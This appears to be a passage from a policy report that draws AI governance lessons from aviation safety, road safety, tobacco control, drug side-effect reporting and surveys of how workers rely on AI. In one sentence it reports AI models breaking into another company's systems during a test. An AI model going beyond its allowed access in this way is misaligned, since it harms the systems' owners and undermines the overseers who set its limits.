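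A run of accidents in the 1990s brought companies and government together. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, recalled in Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that crashes were almost becoming normal. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) formed in 1997 and aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents in US commercial aviation by 80% within ten years. An early CAST overview lists Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations and pilots' unions among its members. The FAA and NASA represented the government.

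The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began by studying past accidents. Its members agreed on a ranked list of changes, the airlines adopted them voluntarily, and the team checked whether each change was working and adjusted it if not. As accidents became rarer, they provided less information, so CAST turned to data from ordinary flights and voluntary reports to find risks before anyone was hurt. Airlines would share such data only if they trusted the FAA not to punish them for what it showed. Randolph said the partnership needed formal protections against enforcement before that trust could develop.

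The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and NASA and the other members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) shared a leading aviation prize for it. How much of the fall CAST caused is uncertain. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and nobody compared the result with an industry that had the new aircraft but no team. The choice of years also makes the fall look larger, because the count starts soon after a cluster of accidents and ends in what was then the safest year on record. Fatal crashes are so rare that one more or less changes the rate a great deal. The effect of safety culture is similarly hard to isolate in Europe, where *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* credits the low accident rate to better technology,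 maintenance, safety management and teamwork as well as to safety culture.

Still, the team probably contributed something, since it got competitors to agree on a list of dangers and then act on it. CAST next aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025, the United States had its deadliest air disaster since 2001.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had adapted MCAS from a military tanker.

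The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking of the 737 MAX. US law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Delegation makes sense because an airliner has far more parts than the FAA has specialists, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became safer. But Boeing's employees were checking an aircraft whose delay would cost their employer money. Boeing also made MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, more powerful during development, and the FAA's own specialists did not fully understand the final version. The FAA's oversight therefore provided less of an independent check than it appeared to. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

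The National Academies list a lack of independence from industry, too few staff and too little technical competence among the weaknesses that undermined Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. Delegating work to industry can hide shortages of staff and competence for years, because the regulator still receives complete, properly signed paperwork. A government that wants to approve frontier AI models would also be tempted to delegate, since most of the people who understand those models work for the developers.

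### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. The tower controller asked an arriving American Airlines regional jet to switch to that runway, which few arrivals used. When the controller pointed out the jet to the helicopter crew, their instructor replied that they had it in sight and would avoid it by eye, a method called visual separation. Homendy testified that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft from a cluster of distant lights. The helicopter and the jet collided 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

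The NTSB found no failure in the engines or controls of either aircraft, and both crews were qualified and probably well rested. The accident came from how the parts combined:

- The route had a ceiling of 200 feet, but the permitted errors in the helicopter's altimeter could add up to about 100 feet, so the crew probably believed they were below the limit.
- Poor radio reception removed the word "circling" from the controller's first warning, and a crew member pressed a microphone switch just as the controller said "pass behind".
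- The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but its designers had made it withhold instructions to climb or descend at low altitude, where they would often be false alarms.
- One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners, although enough staff were on duty to split the work.

Warnings of such a collision had been accumulating for years. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near miss in almost the same place. They came within 200 feet of each other, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The near miss led to the creation of a working group of tower controllers, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not move the route, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The controllers also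 asked for warnings about collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

Several sets of records also contained signs of the danger:

| What the records contained | Period | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 18 a year |
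| Automatic instructions to pilots to avoid another aircraft, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of arriving or departing aeroplanes | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

Much of this data already existed, but nobody had looked at it this way. The FAA calculated some of the figures only after the crash. Encounters within 500 feet happened about 67 times a year, so the 18 voluntary reports probably covered only a fraction of them, even allowing for reports to other systems. Helicopter crews often could not have reported an encounter, because the alarm sounded only in the other cockpit and nobody told them afterwards. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned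 that its aircraft had been setting off alarms.

The FAA also had a computer system that automatically flagged risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it produced 874 preliminary reports for the area, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. The reviewers confused compliance with safety. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, so they overlooked encounters that were legal but dangerous.

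Reason's distinction between a reporting culture and a learning culture fits the collision closely. Controllers at the airport filed 520 safety reports between 2011 and 2023 and told investigators that they felt comfortable doing so. The response higher up failed. Managers at the regional control centre had asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but the request went no further because it was "too political". Controllers coped by relying on visual separation, a habit that one manager described as "just make it work". The just culture was weaker elsewhere in the Air Traffic Organization, where some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. The 2023 survey that FAA officials took as evidence of a strong just culture had covered a different part of the agency.

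In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the FAA's decisions ahead of the helicopter crew's mistake. It begins with the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to review the route or act on recommendations. It also criticises the Army, whose safety system should have detected helicopters flying above the route's altitude limit. On the relevant stretch of Route 4, 49% of the flights that investigators analysed had exceeded the limit at some point.

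An investigator inside the FAA would have found it much harder to reach such a verdict. The board also acted quickly, issuing urgent recommendations about six weeks after the collision to close that stretch of Route 4 whenever the conflicting runway was in use. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that a year after the crash the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

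Getting the FAA to act has taken longer. In September 2026 the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations unacceptable. The FAA has not necessarily carried out the other 22. The main dispute concerns ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a conflict. The NTSB had recommended its wider use before the collision. The NTSB's simulations suggest that ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of 19.

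The FAA has not committed to requiring the equipment. Shepardson reports that the agency's head said it could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. A Senate bill on the subject fell one vote short in the House of Representatives, and the House then passed a different bill by 396 votes to 10. The FAA has reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, is reviewing them in six, and has issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart.

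### Which of aviation's conditions does AI share?

The World Economic Forum opinion piece *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* urges the AI industry to adopt aviation's licensing, teamwork training and confidential reporting. Aviation developed these practices under particular conditions. Four seem especially important, and AI has each only in part: licensed professionals, visible accidents, a shared commercial interest in public trust, and physical evidence.

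Pilots, controllers and mechanics need official certificates to work. Certification gives them common training. It also gives the FAA something to bargain with, because certificate holders value a promise not to suspend them. AI engineers and users generally need no licence, so no regulator can make them a similar offer. The opinion piece proposes separate licences for those who build AI and those who operate it. That would require agreement on what an AI engineer must know, which changes much faster than the skills needed to land an aircraft.

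Many people who use AI at work already hold a professional licence. A medical board could promise not to discipline a doctor who promptly reports having signed off on a wrong dose from an AI note-taker. An engineer at an AI developer has more reason to fear being fired than losing a licence, so the equivalent protection would come from employment law.

Plane crashes are also impossible to overlook because they kill many people at once, often including the crew. Public alarm after crashes has repeatedly forced changes. The crash of TWA Flight 514 led to ASRS, and the accidents of the 1990s led to CAST. European air traffic organisations began to work seriously on safety culture only after a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002.

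Many AI harms are far less visible. The US health model that underestimated how ill Black patients were harmed them one at a time, so no patient could have seen the pattern. Some AI failures are conspicuous, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. But the Potomac collision suggests that visibility matters less than it seems. Everyone could see the crash, but by then 67 people were dead. The earlier near misses, which could have been used to prevent it, came to light only when somebody searched the data for them. AI companies already record enormous numbers of interactions and could search them in the same way, subject to their users' privacy.

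Airlines have a commercial reason to care about each other's safety, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. That helps explain why Boeing and Airbus sit on the same safety team. AI companies have a weaker version of this interest, because if one company's chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, its rivals may gain customers. But a catastrophe could turn the public and lawmakers against the whole industry. Some AI executives have called for companies to slow down together, which suggests that they see a shared stake.

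Aviation companies did not always put public trust first. Airlines at Reagan National scheduled too many flights in the same half-hours, which strained the controllers, and according to the EUROCONTROL paper, competition still keeps companies from sharing much of their data. Cooperation depended on an organisation that brought rivals together and on legal protection for what they disclosed. Both could exist in AI, whether or not AI companies would create them on their own.

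Physical evidence is the hardest condition to judge. After the Potomac collision, investigators recovered the voice and data recorders from both aircraft, found the same altimeter discrepancy in three similar helicopters, and simulated what other warning systems would have done. When an AI system causes harm, there may be no wreckage. The records are on a company's own servers, the company may have replaced the model since, and even its engineers often cannot explain why the model produced a particular output. Any proposal for an AI investigation board has to give the board access to those records.

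AI investigators could have one advantage over crash investigators. If the company has saved the exact version of the model and everything that went into it, they can rerun the event thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. But crash investigators have their evidence largely because rules require aircraft to carry recorders, and even that evidence can be incomplete. The Black Hawk's data recorder should have stored when the crew pressed their microphone switches but did not, and the Army had no routine for checking the recorder after installing it. If a law required AI companies to keep logs, someone would likewise need to check, before anything went wrong, that the logs were complete.

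## How have public health and road safety changed the behaviour of whole populations?

Unlike aviation regulators, who deal mostly with people they have licensed, road safety and public health officials have to reach everyone, including people who resent the advice. Since the 1960s they have made wearing seat belts routine, reduced drink-driving and smoking, and in Sweden brought road deaths to their lowest level since the Second World War. Most of these successes came from combining publicity with laws, policing and safer products, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

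### Seat belts

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. US car makers opposed a requirement to fit belts, and the federal government did not impose one until 1968, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Fitting belts in cars did not ensure that people wore them. In 1984, when New York passed the first state law requiring people to buckle up, a poll found that 65% of Americans opposed such laws. By 1994, 47 states had a belt law of some kind, but a national survey found belt use of only 58%, according to *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey* (Polson, Werth and Enriquez).

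In 2025, 91.3% of adults in front seats in the US wore a seat belt, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency's observers watch real cars, so the figure doesn't depend on drivers reporting their own belt use truthfully. But they did the 2025 count in early June, just after an annual belt campaign, so use over the whole year may be a little lower.

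Advertising alone seems to have achieved little. In one American experiment, researchers used a divided cable television system to show seat belt messages to some households and not others. They found no significant difference in belt use between the two groups of drivers.

North Carolina's Click It or Ticket programme combined advertising with police enforcement, and seat-belt use rose from 63% to 80%. *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (Wakefield, Loken and Hornik, 2010), a review in *The Lancet*, reports that a version in Washington state raised belt use from 83% to as much as 95%. NHTSA also finds higher belt use in states where police may stop a car solely because someone is not wearing a belt. Those states may differ from the rest in other ways, but differences between states would not explain the rises within North Carolina and Washington.

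Governments can also use publicity to help people use existing products safely while better ones spread. *The Use of Television Publicity to Modify Seat Belt Wearing Behaviour*, an Australian government report, credits belt-wearing laws with major reductions in casualties but says that slack or badly placed belts were injuring people. Manufacturers had redesigned the belts, but the new ones would take many years to reach most cars, so the government ran television advertisements on how to adjust the old ones.

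### Drink-driving

Drink-driving is harder to change than belt use, because alcohol impairs the judgement a driver needs to decide not to drive. In 1967 Britain set a legal blood alcohol limit and gave police a roadside breath test, so officers could measure alcohol instead of having to argue about whether a driver was unfit. Police enforcement and decades of television campaigns followed. Drink-drive crashes killed an estimated 1,640 people in Great Britain in 1979 and about 300 in 2022, although safer cars and better emergency care account for part of that fall.

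Researchers disagree about what the campaigns added. A 2004 review found that they typically reduced alcohol-related crashes by 13%. Yadav and Kobayashi (2015) updated it in *A systematic review*, which covers 19 studies. They were able to pool seven of these and found that, on average, the campaigns made no difference to the risk of alcohol-related injury or death (relative risk 1.00, with a margin of error from a 6% reduction to a 6% increase).

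Individual road safety campaigns have had mixed results. During six months of advertising in Wichita, Kansas, serious night-time crashes among people aged 15 to 24 fell by 19% relative to Omaha, Nebraska. In New Zealand, a television campaign aimed mainly at people aged 18 to 24 had no detectable effect on fatal crashes among men under 35.

Yadav and Kobayashi also reported a result that is hard to reconcile with the seat belt evidence. Studies that isolated the effect of publicity showed a median fall of 15.1%, but where police had stepped up enforcement at the same time, the median fall was only 8.6%, and the results ranged from a 36% fall to a 15% rise. Several of the publicity studies came from places such as Vermont, where enforcement was already high, so the advertisements may have worked by reminding drivers of police they already expected to meet. The comparison therefore doesn't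 show that policing weakens a campaign. Wakefield and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, found strong evidence that campaigns combined with enforcement reduce drink-driving. The evidence for combining the two is solid for seat belts but less settled for alcohol.

### Smoking

By the mid-1950s, researchers had robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. About 42% of American adults still smoked in 1965. The main US measures came in over more than thirty years:

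- In 1964, the Surgeon General, the government's leading public health official, formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer.
- From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".
- In 1971, a ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio took effect.
- From the 1990s, more and more states banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars, and many raised tobacco taxes.
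- In 1998, the four largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 52 states and territories. They accepted further limits on advertising and made payments that came to an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

By the early 2020s, about 11% of adults smoked. Some of the clearest evidence is for tobacco taxes, because they change prices on known dates and by known amounts. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%. They have also found that comprehensive advertising bans reduce smoking, while partial bans do little because companies move their spending to whatever advertising remains legal. Smoke-free rules protect bar workers from second-hand smoke even if no customers quit.

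The first cigarette warning was a single line. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies lobbied for it and fought stronger versions, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on each pack. Federal rules then overrode tougher state measures.

Anti-smoking campaigns have a better record than most. Wakefield and colleagues found strong evidence that they discourage young people from starting and help adults to stop, especially when advertisements show the damage smoking does to the body. But governments mostly ran these campaigns alongside higher taxes and smoke-free rules, with no unexposed population for comparison. A few researchers have used differences in timing or exposure to isolate the campaigns' effect, and they still found a benefit. The benefit tends to fade once the advertisements stop, while addiction and tobacco marketing continue.

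Who pays for a campaign also matters. In the late 1990s, tobacco companies began to broadcast advertisements telling young people not to smoke. Teenagers with high exposure to Philip Morris's youth campaign had stronger intentions to smoke. Those with high exposure to the company's advertisements urging parents to talk to their children also had stronger intentions to smoke, and they thought smoking was less harmful. One explanation is that the advertisements gave teenagers hardly any reason not to smoke except their age, and so presented cigarettes as something for adults.

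### When is information enough?

Information has sometimes changed behaviour quickly with little compulsion. After health campaigns advised parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, deaths from sudden infant death syndrome fell by well over half. When American news media reported that aspirin might cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children, parents abruptly bought less aspirin. Warning labels came later and brought a further, smaller fall in the disease. In both cases the advice was simple, parents badly wanted to follow it, and doing so took almost no money or effort.

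Campaigns do much worse against habits, or where people lack the means to act. The US Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 on a campaign against youth drug use. A national evaluation found no improvement in young people's attitudes to marijuana or their use of it, and some evidence that heavier exposure increased the intention to try it, perhaps because the advertisements made the drug seem common. Campaigns for cervical cancer screening had little or no effect where nobody had organised the screening. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns to Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Harm* finds that alcohol campaigns improved knowledge but did not reduce drinking, although most did not state that as an aim. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity* recommends using campaigns as part of larger programmes.

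Wakefield and colleagues conclude that campaigns are more likely to work when they are combined with other measures, and when they promote an occasional action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a daily habit, such as eating well.

### Ralph Nader and the language of personal responsibility

In 1965, the American lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry. The industry had promoted the view that crashes were isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers, poor policing or bad roads. Nader treated car safety as what Kroll and colleagues describe as a problem with interlocking responsibilities across society, and manufacturers had escaped their share. Much of his argument concerned the "second collision", in which the people in a car strike its interior. A driver's mistake may cause the first collision, but the manufacturer's design affects whether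 the steering column crushes the driver's chest in the second.

General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in 1966 its president apologised before a Senate committee. That year Congress passed a law giving the federal government power to set safety standards for cars, which led to the 1968 belt requirement. Nader's most famous chapter criticised the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, but government tests in 1972 found the car handled no worse than comparable models. The argument about the second collision still held, because it did not depend on the Corvair.

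Car makers continued to blame drivers. *Corporate practices and health* traces this tactic through disputes over vehicle standards, alcohol limits, speed limits, compulsory belts and airbags. Tobacco companies similarly blamed smokers in court. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, found that this was central to the defence of US tobacco companies, which won nearly every lawsuit by an injured individual from the 1950s to the mid-1990s.

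In *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (2015), Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues show that tobacco companies rarely spoke of "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". They used the phrase to appeal to liberty in advertising and public statements, and in court to argue that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. Meanwhile, the companies made an informed choice harder by stressing uncertainty in public about dangers their own research had confirmed. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* finds that consumer choice remained a theme in the reports and press releases of Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco between 2011 and 2021.

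Warnings on cigarette packs could even help tobacco companies in court. Their lawyers could argue that smokers had accepted a known risk, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the federal labelling law barred many legal claims that companies should have given stronger warnings. A developer that puts "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot's answers might hope for similar legal protection.

Personal responsibility still matters. Someone who drives home drunk has done something wrong, and the threat of punishment probably stops others from doing it. Whether by mistake or as a trick, the companies treated one person's fault as proof that nobody else had a duty. Swedish road planners later found a way to hold both drivers and designers responsible.

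### Sweden's Vision Zero

The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, when the country already had one of the world's lowest rates of road casualties. The policy's long-term goal is for nobody to die or be seriously injured in traffic. Kim, Muennig and Rosen (2017) note in *Vision zero* that conventional crash analysis attributes 90–95% of crashes to road users. Sweden's planners accepted that people would keep making mistakes and tried to build roads where people would survive them.

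Road planners start from the force that a human body can withstand. Most pedestrians survive being hit by a car travelling below 30 km/h. A well-designed car protects the people inside it at up to about 50 km/h in a side impact and 70 km/h in a frontal one. Where cars could meet head-on at higher speeds, planners must separate them physically or lower the speed. Traffic lights and painted lines do not count as separation, because they work only if everyone obeys them.

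Vision Zero divides responsibility similarly. System designers, who include road authorities and car makers, are responsible for the safety of the whole system. Road users must follow the rules. If they fail to, whether from ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

Sweden's clearest success came on about 3,700 kilometres of wide rural roads and expressways. In the 1990s, almost 100 people a year died on them, nearly a quarter of all deaths on the national road network, as Carlsson (2009) found in *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers*. In 1998, the road authority put a barrier down the middle of one stretch and marked out three lanes, two in one direction and one in the other, with the extra lane switching sides at intervals so that everyone had a chance to overtake. *Median Barriers*, by Trafikverket, the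 Swedish transport administration, recalls that the trial met "considerable scepticism". In-depth investigation of fatal crashes had begun the year before, and Trafikverket's timeline adds higher penalties for speeding in 2006. Vadeby, a Swedish traffic researcher, gives the effect of three of the measures in *Results*:

| Measure | Start | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2+1 roads with a central barrier | 1998 | Down 77% |
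| Speed cameras | 2007 | Down 30% |
| Rural speed limits matched to each road's safety | 2008 | 17 fewer a year |

The number of injury crashes on the rebuilt roads hardly changed, and cars on those with a 90 km/h limit drove slightly faster than before. Drivers were still making mistakes about as often, but far fewer of them died. Barriers work better on some roads than on others. Kim and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which cable barriers increased crashes by 30% and cut the chance of a fatal injury in each crash by 20%. Together those effects would leave deaths almost unchanged (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Barriers had unusual potential to save lives on the Swedish roads, because head-on and run-off crashes had caused more than 70% of the deaths there.

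Swedish road deaths fell from 541 a year around the time the policy began to 270 in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sweden has a plan to end all traffic accident deaths* (2018). The country missed its aim of zero deaths by 2020, when 204 people died. In 2025 the figure was 203, the lowest since the Second World War, as the official statistics agency, Trafikanalys, reports in *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). The agency has excluded suicides from its count since 2010, which makes the long-term fall look somewhat larger than it was. Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the European Union in 2025, at 20 per million inhabitants, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*.

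The measures in the table explain only part of this. If the 77% fall applied to all the roads that had seen almost 100 deaths a year, it would account for about 75 of the 338 lives now saved annually. A Swedish presentation to the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, also lists safer vehicles among the most important measures, citing features such as seat belt reminders and electronic stability control. Vision Zero has done less for people outside cars. *Factors related to the increasing number of seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians* examines this rise in one Swedish urban region between 2003 and 2017.

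### How regulators hear about side effects

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so medicines regulators need to discover dangers after a product has gone on sale. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Doctors, pharmacists, patients and carers can send a report to the medicines regulator even if they only suspect that a medicine or vaccine caused a problem. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which has accepted reports from anyone since 1990. US law requires health workers to report certain events after vaccination, and manufacturers to pass on those they learn about.

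Analysts search the reports for signals, which are patterns that warrant investigation. They read serious cases individually and compare products. Suppose a new drug has 200 reports, 20 of which mention liver damage, while all other drugs together have 100,000 reports, 2,000 of which mention it. Liver damage makes up 10% of the new drug's reports but only 2% of the rest, so the proportional reporting ratio is 10 ÷ 2, or 5. Analysts commonly look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the result passes a statistical test. They then use medical records and controlled studies to find out whether the drug caused the harm.

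A ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver damage five times as likely. To calculate the rate of harm from the drug, analysts would need to know how many people it had injured and how many had taken it. The 20 reports are a poor guide to the number of injuries, because most people never report, some illnesses would have happened anyway, and news coverage can prompt extra reports. The reports also leave out people who took the drug and felt fine.

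Coincidence alone can produce many cases of illness soon after vaccination. If ten million people receive a vaccine, and an illness normally strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year, about 38 of them will fall ill within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine is harmless. Forty reports might therefore be due to chance. But if doctors report only half of such cases, forty reports imply eighty illnesses, about twice as many as expected.

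These reporting systems are most useful for early warning. In 1999, 15 VAERS reports linked RotaShield, a new vaccine for infants, to a dangerous bowel obstruction. In response, US officials recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it a few months later. Controlled studies then confirmed the risk, at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

### What COVID-19 showed about trust

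The pandemic publicly tested the systems that monitor vaccine safety. In April 2021, US officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. Opponents of vaccination presented all deaths reported to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) as deaths caused by vaccines. Anyone can search VAERS, and public trust in it depends on that access, but the access also makes the data easy to misuse.

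Preparedness scores failed beyond the United States and the United Kingdom. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, an international research group, compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful association between such scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted their government and one another more had fewer infections and, among richer countries, higher vaccine coverage. Trust may not have caused all of this, since a competent government could both earn trust and control a disease. Still, a government has to build trust before it needs people to follow its advice.

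People also needed to be able to afford to comply. In a 2021 *BMJ* study of 37 UK population surveys, Smith and colleagues found that fewer than half of people with Covid-19 symptoms said they had isolated fully. People in financial hardship were less likely to do so, and repeating information about how the virus spreads would not have made isolation affordable for them.

### What carries over to AI?

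A roadside observer can see whether a driver is wearing a seat belt, but careful use of AI often leaves no visible sign, as with the clinic's signed AI notes. An official who wanted to run a campaign like Click It or Ticket for AI would therefore struggle to define the offence.

AI's hazards also change much faster than those of the road. The physics of a car crash is the same as in 1959, so a belt habit learned in childhood still protects a driver at seventy. Counting fingers to spot fake pictures worked only until image generators improved. Bommasani and colleagues add that a person can greatly reduce her own risk by buckling up or giving up cigarettes, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. A country can also largely control its own roads and cigarette sales, while software crosses borders easily. The first US state law requiring people to wear seat belts came 25 years after Volvo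 introduced its belt, and we are likely to have far less time to respond to AI.

Vision Zero's division of responsibility transfers more easily to AI. If doctors keep signing drafts without reading them, its third rule would require the supplier and the clinic to change the software or the schedule, not just send another reminder. Road planners have an advantage, though, because they know roughly what speed a pedestrian can survive being hit at, while nobody has an equally firm figure for how many AI drafts a tired doctor can check in an hour.

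Research on campaigns suggests that AI literacy programmes can do only a modest amount alone, because checking a machine's output is a daily habit rather than a single decision. Safer default settings require much less effort from users. Philip Morris's youth advertisements are a good reason to have someone independent evaluate any lessons that AI companies pay for. Weak federal tobacco rules overrode tougher state ones, which is a reason to be wary of OpenAI's similar proposal for AI laws.

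AI companies could improve on the Yellow Card because they can count how often their products are used. A medicines regulator often has to estimate how many people took a drug, but the note-taker's supplier knows exactly how many consultations its software has transcribed. It could divide reported errors by that number to see whether an update had made errors more common, though it would have to allow for errors that nobody reports.

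## What can be asked of the people who use AI?

Sweden's road planners expect drivers to follow the rules and designers to protect people when drivers don't. Dividing responsibility for AI in a similar way requires some idea of how people use it and which of its mistakes they have a fair chance of noticing.

### How people use AI at work

Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). Of these employees who use AI, 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it, and 72% had put in less effort because they could rely on it.

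These figures leave out employees who do not use AI. About 58% of employees used it regularly, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Of the 66%, 24% had accepted output unchecked only rarely, while 42% did so sometimes or more often. The 66% would include both someone who once sent an AI-written birthday message without reading it and a doctor who signs unread notes every day. The figure may also be too low, because people tend to understate conduct that reflects badly on them, even in an anonymous survey.

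About half of the surveyed employees who use AI had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. This was most common among those whose organisation had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. But the survey was taken at one point in time, so it is also possible that organisations imposed bans because their staff were already uploading such material.

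Managers also have trouble seeing the problem, because 57% of these employees had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own. Almost half feared being left behind if they did not use it, and those under more strain reported somewhat more careless use (a correlation of 0.31). Training is not a simple remedy, since employees with AI training reported more careless or inappropriate use than those without (63% against 46%), although they also examined AI output critically more often.

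The survey's fieldwork is almost two years old. Models have since improved, and many workers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of carelessness that occur than to how common each is today.

### China's list of duties for users

Chinese officials have described in unusual detail what users should do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has separate guidelines for general users and for "users in key areas". The second group includes government departments, operators of critical information infrastructure, and users in fields that directly affect public safety or health.

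| Subject | General users | Users in key areas |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Prefer reputable providers and read the terms | Assess the risks and long-term effects, then audit the system regularly |
| Data | Avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily | Limit access, encrypt sensitive data and keep backups |
| Decisions | Recognise AI's limits and set reasonable expectations | Keep AI under human control and analyse cases where people reject its decisions |
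| Preventing harm | Protect children from addiction and excessive use | Be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods |

Most of the duties for key areas suit organisations better than individuals. A hospital can audit a system and keep a manual backup ready, but a nurse cannot. The duties for general users are lighter, though some are unrealistic. For example, TC260 tells people to review the contract or service terms carefully before using a product, which few people do for any software.

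Under the 2024 guidelines, general users have no duty to report faults. TC260 tells service providers to report incidents to the authorities and calls for a system to handle public complaints. It also tells providers to use consent forms and service agreements to help users take on "responsibilities of supervision and control". A company could misuse that advice by writing a contract that makes the customer responsible for the product's errors. Other items counter this by requiring providers to explain a product's limits and monitor its risks while it is running.

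In September 2025, TC260 replaced the guidelines for each group with guidelines for each stage of a system's life, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. It also introduced five levels of risk, which depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports more than 30 measures across research, deployment, operation and use. The measures for users include advice not to enter sensitive data or overuse AI. Organising duties by stage makes it easier to spot a stage nobody covers, but harder for individuals to find their own duties.

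The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expected it to lead to technical standards, and some standards based on the 2024 version were already in force. The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), followed in September 2026. It keeps a section of guidance on using AI applications and includes an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, companies have the main responsibility, alongside government regulation and supervision by the public. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compares the document to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it is not law.

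### Why people accept wrong answers

Overreliance also includes handing AI a decision it should not make. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something people do, regardless of how they feel about the machine. A doctor may distrust an AI note-taker and still sign its drafts because patients are waiting.

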